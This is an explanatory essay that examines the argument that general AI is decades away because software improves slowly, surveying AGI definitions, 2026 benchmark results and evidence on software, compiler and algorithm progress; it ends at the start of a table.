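# Forecasts that general AI is decades away, and the argument from slow software progress

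## The argument and its steps

General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), means an AI system that can do most kinds of cognitive work people do, rather than just one, such as playing chess or translating text. Computer scientists, economists and technology writers have disagreed for decades about when such a system will exist. Many who expect a long wait cite slow progress in software. For half a century, computer chips roughly doubled in speed for the same price every year and a half or so, a trend known as Moore's law, but the programs running on them did not obviously improve as quickly.

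A sceptic might argue that office programs still crash and need patches, and do much the same things they did fifteen years ago on far slower machines. Nobody knows how to write a program that thinks, and faster chips only speed up the programs that people already know how to write. Decades of work by clever people have brought steady, modest gains, and the coming decades will probably bring more of the same. The sceptic concludes that even a mediocre general AI, one that could just about hold down an ordinary desk job, is decades away, and that people who worry about it today are worrying about the wrong thing.

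Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Software has improved slowly over decades.
2. General AI is mainly a software problem, so faster chips will not deliver it.
3. Future progress will resemble past progress.
4. So even a minimally competent general AI is decades or centuries away.
5. A danger that far off does not justify fear now.

A system is "minimally competent," the lowest level that counts as general AI, if it does most non-physical tasks about as well as a typical skilled adult.

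### Who has argued it

In *One Half a Manifesto* (2000), the computer scientist Jaron Lanier contrasted fast-improving chips with software that kept disappointing. He argued that if the next fifty years of software were like the last fifty, computers would not become brilliant autonomous engineers. The Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves wrote *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011) in reply to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected machines to surpass human abilities by 2045. They thought that moment would be "a very long time coming". For *AI Progress Estimate*, a blog post he updated from 2012 to 2017, the economist Robin Hanson asked veteran AI researchers how far their fields had come in twenty years. He concluded that, at current rates of progress, human-level AI was probably at least a century away.

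They do not all accept every step. Lanier gives no date for general AI, and regards AI as a belief system more than a technology. His position on step 5 is also odd. He called the maddening features of computers "the best insurance our species has for long term survival", but he feared that technology would widen the gap between the ultra-rich and everybody else until the two hardly looked like one species. Allen and Greaves rely very little on step 1, because the slowness that concerns them is in the science of the mind, not in ordinary programming. Hanson's evidence also comes from AI research rather than from software in general. He is the most committed of them to steps 3 and 4, but he accepts step 5 only with a qualification. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, he said it was too early to put much effort into AI risk,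 but that nobody should ignore it completely.

### The forecasting terms

Step 3 uses a forecasting method with its own terms, which a kitchen renovation can illustrate. A couple wants to know when they will be able to cook at home again. Their builder's plan allows six weeks: one for ripping out the old kitchen, two for pipes and wiring, two for cabinets and one for tiles. They could also set the plan aside and ask the five households on their street that have redone their kitchens. Those renovations took 9, 11, 12, 14 and 30 weeks.

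Asking the neighbours is taking the *outside view*, which means forecasting from past cases instead of the details of the case at hand. The five kitchens are the *reference class*, the set of past cases that the couple judges similar to their own. The *base rate* is how often or how fast something happened in those cases, and here it gives a forecast of about twelve weeks. The outside view can be more accurate than the plan because the neighbours' totals already include delays that no plan lists, such as a cabinet arriving in the wrong size.

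The method's weakness is the choice of cases to compare. The household that took 30 weeks may also have knocked down a wall, in which case it does not belong in the comparison. Or the couple's builder may have a new tool that halves the work, which would make all five neighbours' times out of date.

In writing about AI, a *timeline* is a forecast of when AI will reach some stated level, and the best ones give probabilities by year. If the couple took their timeline directly from the neighbours, it would be a 20% chance of a working kitchen by week 9, 60% by week 12 and 80% by week 14. Their *median forecast* would be week 12, when the chance first passes 50%. For a group of forecasters, "median" means the middle answer, so the date attributed to "the median expert" is usually the middle one among many people's own 50% dates.

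Readers learn little from an AI timeline unless they know exactly what it predicts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Their median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 69 years earlier than their median date for the full automation of labour. The two targets sound nearly the same, and a person could quote either date as "what experts think".

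### What would refute each step

Step 1 is a measurement, so anyone with the data can check it once a unit is chosen, such as speed, error rate or hours of programming per new feature. Lanier relied mostly on everyday experience, such as a file-indexing program that took an hour on an old laptop and all night on a much better one ten years later. Figures showing large gains from better programs on unchanged hardware would refute the step. Lanier acknowledged that speech recognition and translation had improved. That concession matters more than it seemed to in 2000, because those are AI programs, and the history of word processors and operating systems may be a poor guide to their progress.

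Step 2 is a claim about which ingredient is missing, and it has a weak and a strong reading. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015), a numbered summary of the essay by Allen and Greaves, opens with the weak reading, that human-level AI takes software as well as hardware. Hardly anyone would deny that, but step 4 does not follow from it, since a fairly simple program might become very capable with enough hardware. The sceptic needs the strong reading, that good programs are the scarce ingredient and hardware cannot replace them. Lanier came close to this when he remarked that somebody would have to write the software that sets off machine self-improvement, and that humans had shown no sign of being able to. Allen and Greaves supplied a reason. They argued that nobody can create that software without a deep scientific understanding of cognition, and that this understanding comes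 slowly because of what they called the complexity brake, by which they meant that the further scientists get into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to go on.

This makes step 2 fairly vulnerable to counterexamples. If a machine became broadly capable without its makers having a deep theory of cognition, the reason Allen and Greaves gave would be wrong. If it became capable mainly because its makers gave familiar methods more *compute* (the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system), the strong reading would also be wrong.

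Step 3 is a statistical inference that takes an outside view, with the history of computing as its reference class. In the AI Impacts interview, Hanson said the most reasonable default is to assume that AI progress will look like past progress in computer science and other technical areas. The inference could fail if the history of computing is the wrong reference class, or if whatever set the old pace has changed.

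For software, the obvious new tool is AI that does the programming. Lanier did not expect it, but he did ask whether software is unwieldy only because of human error or by its nature, and the tool's effect depends on the answer. He wrote that no question about the future of mankind was more important if one gave the grand scenarios of machine takeover any credence at all. He found some support for the second answer, which he described as metaphorical, in biological evolution, which has also never produced a fast way to rework a large and complicated system. Programmers that were not human might also have some of the bad habits that spoil software, such as saving time now at the expense of whoever has to change the program later.

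In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, Naam defends step 3 with a different argument. He points out that corporations already have far more than human intelligence and work on improving themselves. Intel uses tens of thousands of employees and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors and better software for designing them, yet this has not led to runaway self-improvement. The argument is a fair reply to anyone who expects an overnight explosion, but it is much weaker evidence against a doubling in the speed of progress, which would be enough to cut a hundred-year forecast to fifty.

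Step 4 is a forecast, and a minimally competent system arriving in 2030 would refute it. Until then, a critic can challenge how the sceptic derives it. A date depends on the rate of progress and the distance left, and the first three steps supply only the rate. If a field covers 1% of the whole distance each year, it needs 90 years when 90% remains but only 10 when 10% remains. AI Impacts made roughly this complaint about Allen's essay. A reader who knows only that progress is slow and the distance is long can't easily tell whether AI will miss a particular date. Hanson's post is stronger here because it gives a rough figure for the distance.

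Allen and Greaves argued against the claim that machines will soon surpass all human capabilities. Even if they were entirely right, their conclusion would not automatically apply to a system that does ordinary office work adequately, because building one requires less progress.

Refuting the earlier steps would not show that step 4 is false, either. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, published by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, argues for a late date on economic grounds. It argues that the feedback that matters comes more from broad automation and the reinvestment of what it produces than from AI improving its own software, and so expects no substantial acceleration until AI has already automated much of the economy. Someone could hold that view and still think software has been improving very quickly.

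Step 5 is a practical judgement, and no measurement can refute it by itself. Hanson compared early work on AI risk to asking people in the year 1000 to deal with nuclear war or social media addiction. They would have known too little about either to help, and their descendants would have had more knowledge and resources. Whether the comparison holds depends on how long preparation takes and on the chance that AI comes early, which can't be read off an average date.

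In Hanson's example, the average expected wait for AI is 200 years. If progress is smooth, AI arrives after 200 years, give or take 10%, and people alive today can do little about it. If AI instead comes in one jump that could happen in any year, the chance is half a percent a year, or nearly 10% over the next twenty years. Hanson thinks the smooth case is much closer to the truth. Someone who agreed with him about the 200 years but not about the smoothness could consistently accept step 4 and reject step 5.

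### Where matters stand in December 2026

AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI laboratories. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that AI wrote more than 80% of the code the company was adding to its products and systems in May, but warned that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity. Google (2026) reported 75% for its own new code. Yet the experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gave a median date of 2050 for a demanding form of general AI, assuming it arrives this century. Some forecasters expect rapid progress, though. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect AI that could replace a company's human AI researchers in 2027. The puzzle is why so many informed people still expect general AI to take decades when AI already writes most of the code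 at the companies trying to build it.

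## What counts as a minimally competent general AI

Forecasters differ widely on how capable a system must be to count as general AI. The definitions below are ordered roughly from easiest to hardest to meet.

### Four bars

Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) is an open question on a forecasting website, where about 1,800 people have given dates. To count as "weakly general", a single system has to:

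- pass a text-only Turing test, in which judges chat with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which;
- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which are short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to;
- match the 75th percentile of students on the maths section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, after seeing fewer than ten past papers in training;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen alone, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

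The system must pass every test. It must also be able to do things like explain its answer to an SAT problem, so four separate programs behind one menu would not count. Metaculus closes the question when somebody demonstrates such a system, or when its developers credibly state that it could pass. Sarma and colleagues point out that a forecasting site has to narrow general AI down to something it can check, which probably makes its dates earlier than those from surveys.

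In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, counted three of the four tests as met, with only the Atari game left, Blockchain News reported. The median forecast on Metaculus was 16 April 2027 in September 2025. By June 2026 it had moved more than a year later, to 23 June 2028, although AI had improved a great deal in those nine months. In July 2026 the Metaculus question was still open, and the median was 3 September 2027.

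Forecasters probably moved their dates back because they noticed that hardly anyone had a reason to make a chatbot learn a 1984 video game under the stated conditions, not because they had become more pessimistic about AI.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, defines "minimal AGI" as an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, with no fixed list of tests. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he expects "full AGI" three to six years after minimal AGI. Full AGI would cover the whole range of human cognition, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies. Frontier Voices' profile *Shane Legg* gives a looser version of the minimal standard, in which an AI qualifies when it stops failing in ways that would surprise us in a person. To decide whether a system qualifies,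 Legg proposed testing it on a set of tasks with known human results, then having expert teams search at length for anything ordinary it can't do, so that one glaring weakness would be enough for it to fail.

*Levels of AGI*, first posted in 2023 by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, compares AI with a more skilled group of people. It grades systems on how well and how broadly they perform. A "Competent" general AI does most non-physical tasks at least as well as the median skilled adult, and "minimally competent" refers to that level here. According to *AGI Defined*, a summary of the paper, the researchers placed the large models of the time one level lower, at "emerging AGI".

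Most adults can't prepare a company's accounts, so a system that does it badly may still match a typical person. The word "skilled" sets a higher standard, because to be Competent at accounting, the system would have to match the median accountant. But "most tasks" allows odd failures that Legg would not, so a system could be Competent without being a minimal AGI.

No one is responsible for deciding when a system reaches the Competent level, and the paper did not include an official test. Google DeepMind has since published a newer framework, and a 2026 contest invited people to build tests for five of the faculties in it: learning, metacognition (judging one's own thinking), attention, executive functions such as planning, and social cognition. Lothian (2026), in *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026*, describes an entry in which a model schedules staff shifts. Ordinary software can compute the best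 possible schedule, so the model's answer gets an exact score.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires general AI to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It starts from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from decades of test results. It takes ten abilities from the theory, including reasoning, vision, working memory and long-term memory storage, and adapts psychologists' tests to measure them in AI. Each ability is worth ten points out of a hundred. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and its successor GPT-5 scored 57%, with long-term memory storage among the weakest areas.

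The total is the average of ten ability scores, so lacking one ability lowers it by at most ten points. But superhuman maths earns no extra points, so a system still needs all ten abilities to reach 100%.

### What one weak ability does to the date

Suppose a system scores 95% on nine abilities and 5% on the tenth. Its average is (9 × 95 + 5) / 10 = 86%. A second system scores 86% on all ten. Both systems pass if general AI requires an average of at least 80%, but only the second passes if it requires at least 80% on every ability.

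The first system then qualifies only when its weakest ability, now at 5%, reaches 80%. That takes 15 years at five points a year, or three years at 25. Two forecasters who define general AI differently could agree on every fact about this system, including how fast it is improving, and still disagree about whether general AI is already here or 15 years away.

Neither rule is right for every ability. An employer can work around a system's weak hearing by sending it text, but a weakness in storing long-term memories affects almost every job. An office worker who forgot every client and correction overnight would soon lose her job, however good she was at maths.

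### What AI systems had achieved by December 2026

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a set of small games with no instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal, learn how the game works and plan how to win. Language and general knowledge don't help. People can solve all the games, but the best AI models scored under 1% when the test came out in March 2026.

By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on the standard set-up, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In November the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

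GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% on a different set-up, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* advertised that number. The two set-ups differ mainly in memory. On the standard one, a model carries forward only the notes it writes for itself. The adapted one also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long histories. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised OpenAI for basing talk of an AGI era on the higher score. ARC Prize publishes both scores, which seems fair, since people also keep their train of thought from one move to the next. But it thinks a future general AI should be able to manage on the standard set-up.

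ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles, and counted how many actions they needed. With the adapted set-up, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. This is good evidence that AI can learn a small, unfamiliar world at least as efficiently as people. It is weaker evidence about office work, because the games have fixed rules and definite endings. ARC Prize says it is "not claiming that it is AGI".

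Some definitions of general AI require physical skill, though the Competent bar does not. A stricter Metaculus question about general AI requires a robot to assemble a complicated model car, and its median forecast in July 2026 was 8 November 2030. Also in July 2026, Anthropic reported that leading language models could not control humanoid robots without a separately trained controller, and mostly failed when they had to drive the joints themselves.

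Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a November test in which models controlled a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised a task five times, kept only its own notes and code, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes.

Real objects are harder for AI to handle. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed 41.2% of attempts at 16 tasks with a real two-armed robot, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt, which no AI had done before on that test. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks language models first and second among robot-control systems, but finds that robots are still slow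 and that most real-robot tasks remain unsolved. Anyone who thinks minimal competence includes ordinary human dexterity can still say that AI falls short, but would find it harder to argue that progress is slow.

### What people say is still missing

Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, argued in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, in early 2026 that general AI had not arrived. She was answering the policy writer Dean Ball, who had called Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 basically AGI. Cotra said the model could not, for example, run a vending machine at a profit, and she didn't think better prompts would fix this. In her view, AI agents are worse than people at learning on the job and at flexible long-term memory, so they do badly on long, open-ended projects even though they beat experts at one-off tasks.

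Opus 4.5 was an old model by December, but the complaint about memory still applies to newer ones. Even the market research firm Forrester, in its September 2026 post *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, grants that Astra loses whatever it learns during a session when the session ends, and that today's models don't adapt to a colleague's preferences over months.

Another common objection is that AI is unreliable over long stretches of work. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, mentions AI agents that spent six days on research and produced papers that reviewers rejected. Writing a publishable paper in six days is a demanding standard, since most skilled adults could not do it either.

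*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* goes further and claims that language models have made no progress at all on continual learning, reliability, generalisation and three other basic problems. For generalisation, this is hard to reconcile with the ARC-AGI-3 results. The sceptic's case is much stronger for continual learning, the ability to keep picking up skills and facts after training.

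The best models of December 2026 probably match the median skilled adult most of the time on self-contained computer tasks that take a few hours. Nobody has shown that they can do so in jobs that depend on what a worker learned last month. Whether AI has reached the Competent level depends largely on how many jobs are like that.

Different definitions explain only part of the disagreement. Cotra proposed a much more demanding standard, a "self-sufficient AI population" that could run its own power stations, build its own chips and keep growing in number if every human died. She thinks this is more likely than not within ten years, well before 2050, the median date the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave for a less extreme target. Sarma and colleagues also found that people who share a definition and look at the same data still predict very different dates.

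### Who moved the goalposts

Sceptics and enthusiasts accuse each other of changing the definition of general AI to suit themselves. Readers can check these accusations by comparing what somebody wrote before a result with what they accepted afterwards.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is the usual example of a sceptic who raises the standard for general AI. When Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, announced on 6 September 2026 that "AGI has arrived", Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester complains that Marcus helped to develop *A Definition of AGI* but then switched to ten requirements from a bet, several of which sound more like superintelligence.

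The charge is weaker than it looks. If these are the ten tasks in the bet Marcus made with the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage at the end of 2024, he chose them long before Astra existed. He also didn't need them to argue that Astra falls short, because a system that can't store long-term memories doesn't match the well-educated adult either. And Marcus did give Astra some credit. In the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, gleem quotes him calling it "pretty impressive".

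Some definitions set the bar far too high. *If your AGI definition excludes most humans it sucks* argues that a definition of general intelligence should include at least the average person, and that many current ones would exclude almost everyone. The same objection applies to Legg's full AGI, which includes the ability to develop theories and compose symphonies, if anyone treats it as the minimum.

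On the other side, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters at Astra's launch that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" (Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Brockman's remark is much vaguer, and no test result could show it to be wrong.

Forrester did better in one respect by writing down its criteria in August 2025, 13 months before it applied them. But its first stage only requires a system to work effectively "within a specific domain under close supervision", which is hardly general. Even by that standard, Forrester judged Astra barely over the threshold on two of its three criteria.

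In *No Virginia AGI is not imminent*, Marcus made the same accusation against Legg, who had defined AGI as doing better than the typical person at nearly every kind of thinking that people ordinarily manage. Marcus called this a subtle redefinition that moved the goalposts dramatically. Since 2009, according to Frontier Voices, Legg has forecast even odds of AGI by 2028. That consistency would be less impressive if the target had become easier. In his defence, Legg now states the harder target separately and gives it a later date.

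When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove general AI. Replacing its tests as AI masters them is consistent with that statement, though it could look like changing the standard for general AI after AI has met it.

Setting a standard for general AI in advance makes it harder to change the standard later, but the standard can still be a poor one. Metaculus has kept the same four tests since 2020, and in July 2026 its forecasters were still waiting for a system that could officially pass them. The main obstacle was an old Atari game.

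## How fast ordinary software has improved

Step 1 of the sceptic's argument, that software has improved slowly over decades, depends on what "improved" means. A company might write a new payroll program with half as many programmers as before, a gain in productivity. The program might crash less often or respond sooner, a gain in quality. Or it might use a better *algorithm*, a step-by-step method for solving a problem, that works out the same payroll with a tenth of the calculation. One of these can improve while another gets worse, and people on both sides have used evidence about one to draw conclusions about another.

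### Bloat and brittleness

Lanier called the gap between chips and software the "Great Shame" of computer science. He saw "a reverse Moore's Law", in which programs become slower and more bloated until they use up whatever speed and memory new machines provide. He wrote in 2000 that computers often took longer to respond to a keypress than they had fifteen years earlier. Programmers have a similar half-joking saying, called Wirth's law after the Swiss computer scientist Niklaus Wirth, that software slows down faster than hardware speeds up, but it is too vague to test.

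Lanier offered several explanations. With many algorithms, a job twice as large takes much more than twice as long, so a faster computer can still take longer if people give it larger jobs. The parts of a computer also improve at different rates. His file-indexing program went from taking an hour to taking all night because disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of the connections used to read the disks.

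But he mostly blamed what he called brittleness, and wrote that software "breaks before it bends". A bridge with one loose bolt usually stays up, whereas one wrong character can stop a program. New code also has to work with old code that other people wrote for other purposes, and the larger a program gets, the more ways its parts can conflict.

In *One Half of an Argument*, Kurzweil (2001) invited Lanier to try doing real work on a fifteen-year-old computer. He thought programs responded slowly mainly because users kept asking for more features, and that faster chips would soon remove the delays if users were content with the features they had. He also noted that in 1985, $5,000 bought a speech recognition program that knew 1,000 words, needed three hours of training and could not follow continuous speech. By 2001, a $50 program knew 100,000 words, needed five minutes of training and could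 follow continuous speech.

Kurzweil is probably right about the delays. Suppose Lanier's new laptop held fifty times as many files as his old one, and indexing them took eight hours instead of one. The program would be handling about six times as many files per hour, even though Lanier waited longer. The speech example is weaker than it looks, because faster chips and the lower prices that companies can charge in a mass market must have caused some of the 10,000-fold rise in vocabulary per dollar over 16 years.

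Kurzweil and Lanier also disagreed about whether brittleness is inevitable. Kurzweil worked on pattern recognition, where engineers used neural networks and other methods that adjust themselves to data instead of writing out every rule. He argued that such systems could become more complex without becoming more brittle. Lanier had already considered the idea of a neural network that grows with Moore's law until it can rewrite its own operating system, and he found it unconvincing. In every example he knew, the parts of a system that could change quickly could not change very much. Germs, for example, soon adapt to new drugs but would take a very long time to evolve into owls.

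Kurzweil's position has held up better. The leading AI models of 2026 are neural networks, which make plenty of mistakes but don't crash when a request is misspelt. Retraining has also greatly changed what they can do. Lanier's complaints are still fair for hand-written programs.

### The complexity brake

To support their idea of a complexity brake, Allen and Greaves described brain research as slow laboratory work, with occasional insights that nobody can schedule and new theories that sometimes force scientists to reconsider what they thought was settled. They thought AI research had a similar problem, since a program that played excellent chess could not use that skill to play anything else.

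Besides understanding the brain, they considered copying one without fully understanding it and building something equivalent from scratch, according to the summary by AI Impacts. They judged both unlikely by 2045, because copying a brain would still require knowing how its parts behave, and AI researchers building from scratch would meet the same complexity brake.

Kurzweil had an answer to the point about complexity before Allen and Greaves made it. In his reply to Lanier, he estimated that the human genome contains only about 23 million bytes of useful information once the repetition is removed, less than Microsoft Word took up. The instructions for growing a brain must therefore be far simpler than its 100 trillion connections. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone needs to program intelligence connection by connection, but a weaker reason to expect quick progress, because even short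 instructions can be very hard to work out from the finished brain.

In *Kurzweil responds*, a reply to Allen and Greaves's essay, Kurzweil (2011) answered the charge that software lags behind hardware by citing a 2010 report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The report described a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and algorithms of 1988. By 2003 it took about a minute, which is roughly 43 million times faster. Better processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000.

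Neither side foresaw how AI would become broadly capable. Kurzweil expected engineers to learn the methods of intelligence from detailed models of several hundred brain regions, which he thought would exist within thirty years. Companies instead trained neural networks on enormous amounts of text, without those models or the deep theory of cognition that Allen and Greaves had thought necessary. Allen and Greaves's claim has failed as a general rule about capable AI, though it could still prove right about abilities today's systems lack, such as continuing to learn on the job.

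### Brooks's arithmetic

In *No Silver Bullet*, the computer scientist Fred Brooks (1986) made a more careful forecast of slow progress in programming: no single development in technology or management would bring a tenfold improvement in productivity, reliability or simplicity within ten years.

He divided the difficulties of programming into *essential* and *accidental* ones, using "accidental" in Aristotle's sense of incidental. A programmer writing a payroll system, for example, has to find out what the company pays someone who is called in on a public holiday during unpaid leave, and make that rule fit with all the others. This work is essential because any correct payroll program has to get it right. She also has to express the rule in a programming language, wait for the computer to run it and fix her typing mistakes. That work is accidental, and better tools can reduce it.

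Brooks argued that the great advances of the past had mostly removed accidental work. The largest was the high-level language, which lets people write instructions in terms closer to the problem than to the machine. He reported that most observers credited these languages with at least a fivefold gain in productivity. He expected later improvements in languages to bring less, because programmers can move away from machine code only once.

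If a fraction *a* of all effort is accidental, a perfect tool that removes all of it raises productivity by a factor of 1 / (1 − *a*). Productivity doubles if half the effort is accidental, rises fivefold if 80% is, and rises tenfold if 90% is. Real tools remove only part of the accidental effort. If half the effort is accidental, a tool that made that half ten times faster would cut project time to 0.5 + 0.05 = 55% of the original, a gain of about 1.8 times.

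The conclusion then depends on how large *a* is. In *"No Silver Bullet" Refined*, Brooks (1995) put it at about half or less, but said that this was only his opinion and that measurement could settle the question. He added that none of his critics had claimed a figure as high as nine-tenths.

His forecast held up well. Nine years later, he wrote that the remedies promoted so vigorously in 1986 and 1987 had not had the dramatic effects their inventors claimed. He had also expected the innovations of the time to produce a tenfold gain together, but by 1995 he thought this had been too optimistic.

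Brooks collected a few estimates of how much software productivity had improved. Capers Jones, who studied software projects, believed that structured methods had tripled productivity between equivalent business programs written ten years apart. Ed Yourdon, another software expert, saw people getting a fivefold improvement from workstations and better tools. Tom DeMarco had not seen any organisation improve tenfold in ten years.

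A threefold gain in ten years is a doubling about every six years, which is also Kurzweil's estimate. He based it on forty years of developing software, and said that three or four people could now do in a few months what a dozen or more had needed a year or more to do 25 years earlier. Three people working for three months is 9 person-months, and twelve people working for a year is 144, so the gain is sixteenfold, or four doublings in 25 years. If the smaller team is four people working for five months, the gain is only sevenfold, or a doubling about every nine years. "Yannis' Law", described in the blog post *Yannis' Law and Proebsting's law* (2005), also gives six years.

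These are experienced people's impressions, and their agreement may be partly luck. But if productivity doubles about every six years, it would rise more than 300-fold in fifty years. That would not be slow in most industries, but it looks slow beside computer chips, which would improve about ten-billion-fold in the same period if they doubled every year and a half. Brooks thought that hardware was the anomaly. He wrote that no other technology since civilisation began had improved its performance for the price a millionfold in thirty years.

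The estimates also leave out the sharing of finished software, which Brooks considered the most important long-run trend in the field. If a thousand companies buy the same payroll program, its developers have in effect become a thousand times more productive. But copying a program does not make new ones easier to write, so the sceptic can reasonably exclude sharing.

A large gap in Brooks's arithmetic is that it limits what a tool can do only while people still do the essential work. He considered whether AI might be an exception and decided that it would not be, because the difficulty lies in "deciding what to say, not saying it". But the limit would not apply to an AI agent that could also decide what to say.

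### Faster programs from better compilers

The most careful evidence of slow progress comes from compilers, the programs that translate what a programmer writes into instructions for a chip. A good compiler also optimises these instructions, rearranging them so that the program runs faster. In 1998 the computer scientist Todd Proebsting proposed a counterpart to Moore's law, in which advances in compilers double computing power only every 18 years.

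*On Proebsting's Law* (Scott, 2001) explains how Proebsting arrived at 18 years per doubling. He assumed that optimisation makes programs run about four times faster, which is two doublings, and that compiler research had taken about 36 years to achieve this. He chose the two figures so that the result would resemble the 18 months of Moore's law, and his law was therefore partly a joke.

Scott then tested it by running a standard collection of programs on a workstation with optimisation switched off and comparing the results with the best speeds the manufacturer had published for a nearly identical machine. Optimisation made eight ordinary programs 3.3 times faster on average, and nine scientific programs 8.1 times faster. If compiler research began in 1955, the gain for ordinary programs was less than 3% a year, or a doubling about every 26 years. For scientific programs it was about 5%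 a year, while hardware was improving by about 60% a year.

The comparison slightly understates what compilers contribute, because Scott's compiler still improved the code a little with optimisation switched off. A programmer's 2022 blog post, also titled *On Proebsting's Law*, avoids this problem by comparing 2010 and 2020 versions of a popular compiler on the same 3D graphics code. Most of the code ran 10–20% faster with the newer version, which took about twice as long to compile it. At that pace, speed would double only about every fifty years. But the experiment took one evening and used code that the programmer had already tuned by hand, so there was probably little left to improve.

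Compilers did improve slowly by this measure, but the measure is narrow. A compiler usually keeps the method the programmer chose. If she sorts a list of names by comparing every name with every other, the compiler can speed up each comparison, but it will not normally replace her method with a better one. Compiler research also makes programmers more productive. Scott cites the computer scientist Bill Pugh, who pointed out that optimisation lets programmers use convenient languages without giving up too much speed.

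### Late and over budget

Sceptics can also point to the many software projects that go badly wrong. In *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier Than You Think*, Bent Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier (2011) compared the budgets and final costs of 1,471 projects, most of them at public agencies in the United States. The average project went 27% over budget, but on average the worst sixth cost 200% more than planned and took almost 70% longer.

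One-sixth of the projects overran by 200%, which adds about 33 percentage points to the average and so accounts for the whole 27% overrun. If these are simple averages, the other five-sixths came in about 8% under budget on average.

But an overrun compares a project with its forecast, not with a similar project from ten years earlier. As their tools improve, managers may attempt more ambitious systems, and so deliver more each time while still missing their budgets by the same margin. The study is good evidence that people are bad at predicting the cost of large software projects, but it provides hardly any evidence about how fast software improves.

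### The uneven record of algorithms

The production-planning problem that Kurzweil cited is only one case, and people tend to cite the cases with the most impressive numbers. Katja Grace, who later led AI Impacts, examined a wider range of cases in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013). She gathered records of performance in logic problems, chess and Go, the factoring of large numbers, physics simulations, optimisation and machine learning. Where she could, she separated the gains due to better algorithms from those due to faster machines.

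In these fields, better algorithms had contributed roughly 50–100% as much as better hardware. Chess programs, for example, had gained about 50 points a year for four decades on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. Hardware seemed to account for about half of that gain. The rates varied widely, even between related problems. Some programs for mixed integer programming, which finds the best plan when choices must be whole numbers (such as how many lorries to send out), had roughly doubled in speed every year on the same hardware. In competitions for programs that solve logic problems, performance had improved by only 5–15% a year.

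Grace warned that some of her examples had attracted attention because they had improved so much. Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson dealt with this problem in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021) by starting from textbooks. They used 57 textbooks and more than 1,100 research papers to trace the history of 113 "families" of algorithms. A family contains all the main methods for solving one problem, such as sorting a list or finding the shortest route through a network.

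They measured progress by how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem. Sorting shows why size matters. A simple method that compares every pair of items takes about *n*² steps for *n* items, while a better one takes about *n* × log₂ *n*. For a thousand items, the simple method takes about a million steps and the better one about 10,000, so the better method is about 100 times faster. For a million items, the simple method takes about a trillion steps and the better one about 20 million, so the better method is about 50,000 times faster.

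About half of the families had improved little or not at all, but 14% had improved so much that people could use them in completely new ways. 30% of the families had improved at least as fast as hardware for problems with a million items, and 43% had for problems with a billion items.

Sceptics can fairly point to the half of algorithm families that barely improved. Even a lot of research on a particular problem doesn't guarantee a better algorithm for it. But some families stopped improving because their algorithms were already close to the best possible. Mathematicians have proved that any method that sorts *n* items by comparing them needs at least roughly *n* × log₂ *n* comparisons in general, and programmers have had methods that good since the 1940s.

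Counting steps on paper can also overstate progress. An algorithm that needs fewer steps in theory may be slower in practice at any problem size people use, or so complicated that nobody programs it. Grace's records of real performance are a useful check, and they also include large gains from algorithms.

### Which quantities were slow

Converting the estimates into doubling times makes them easier to compare.

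| What improved | Basis | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
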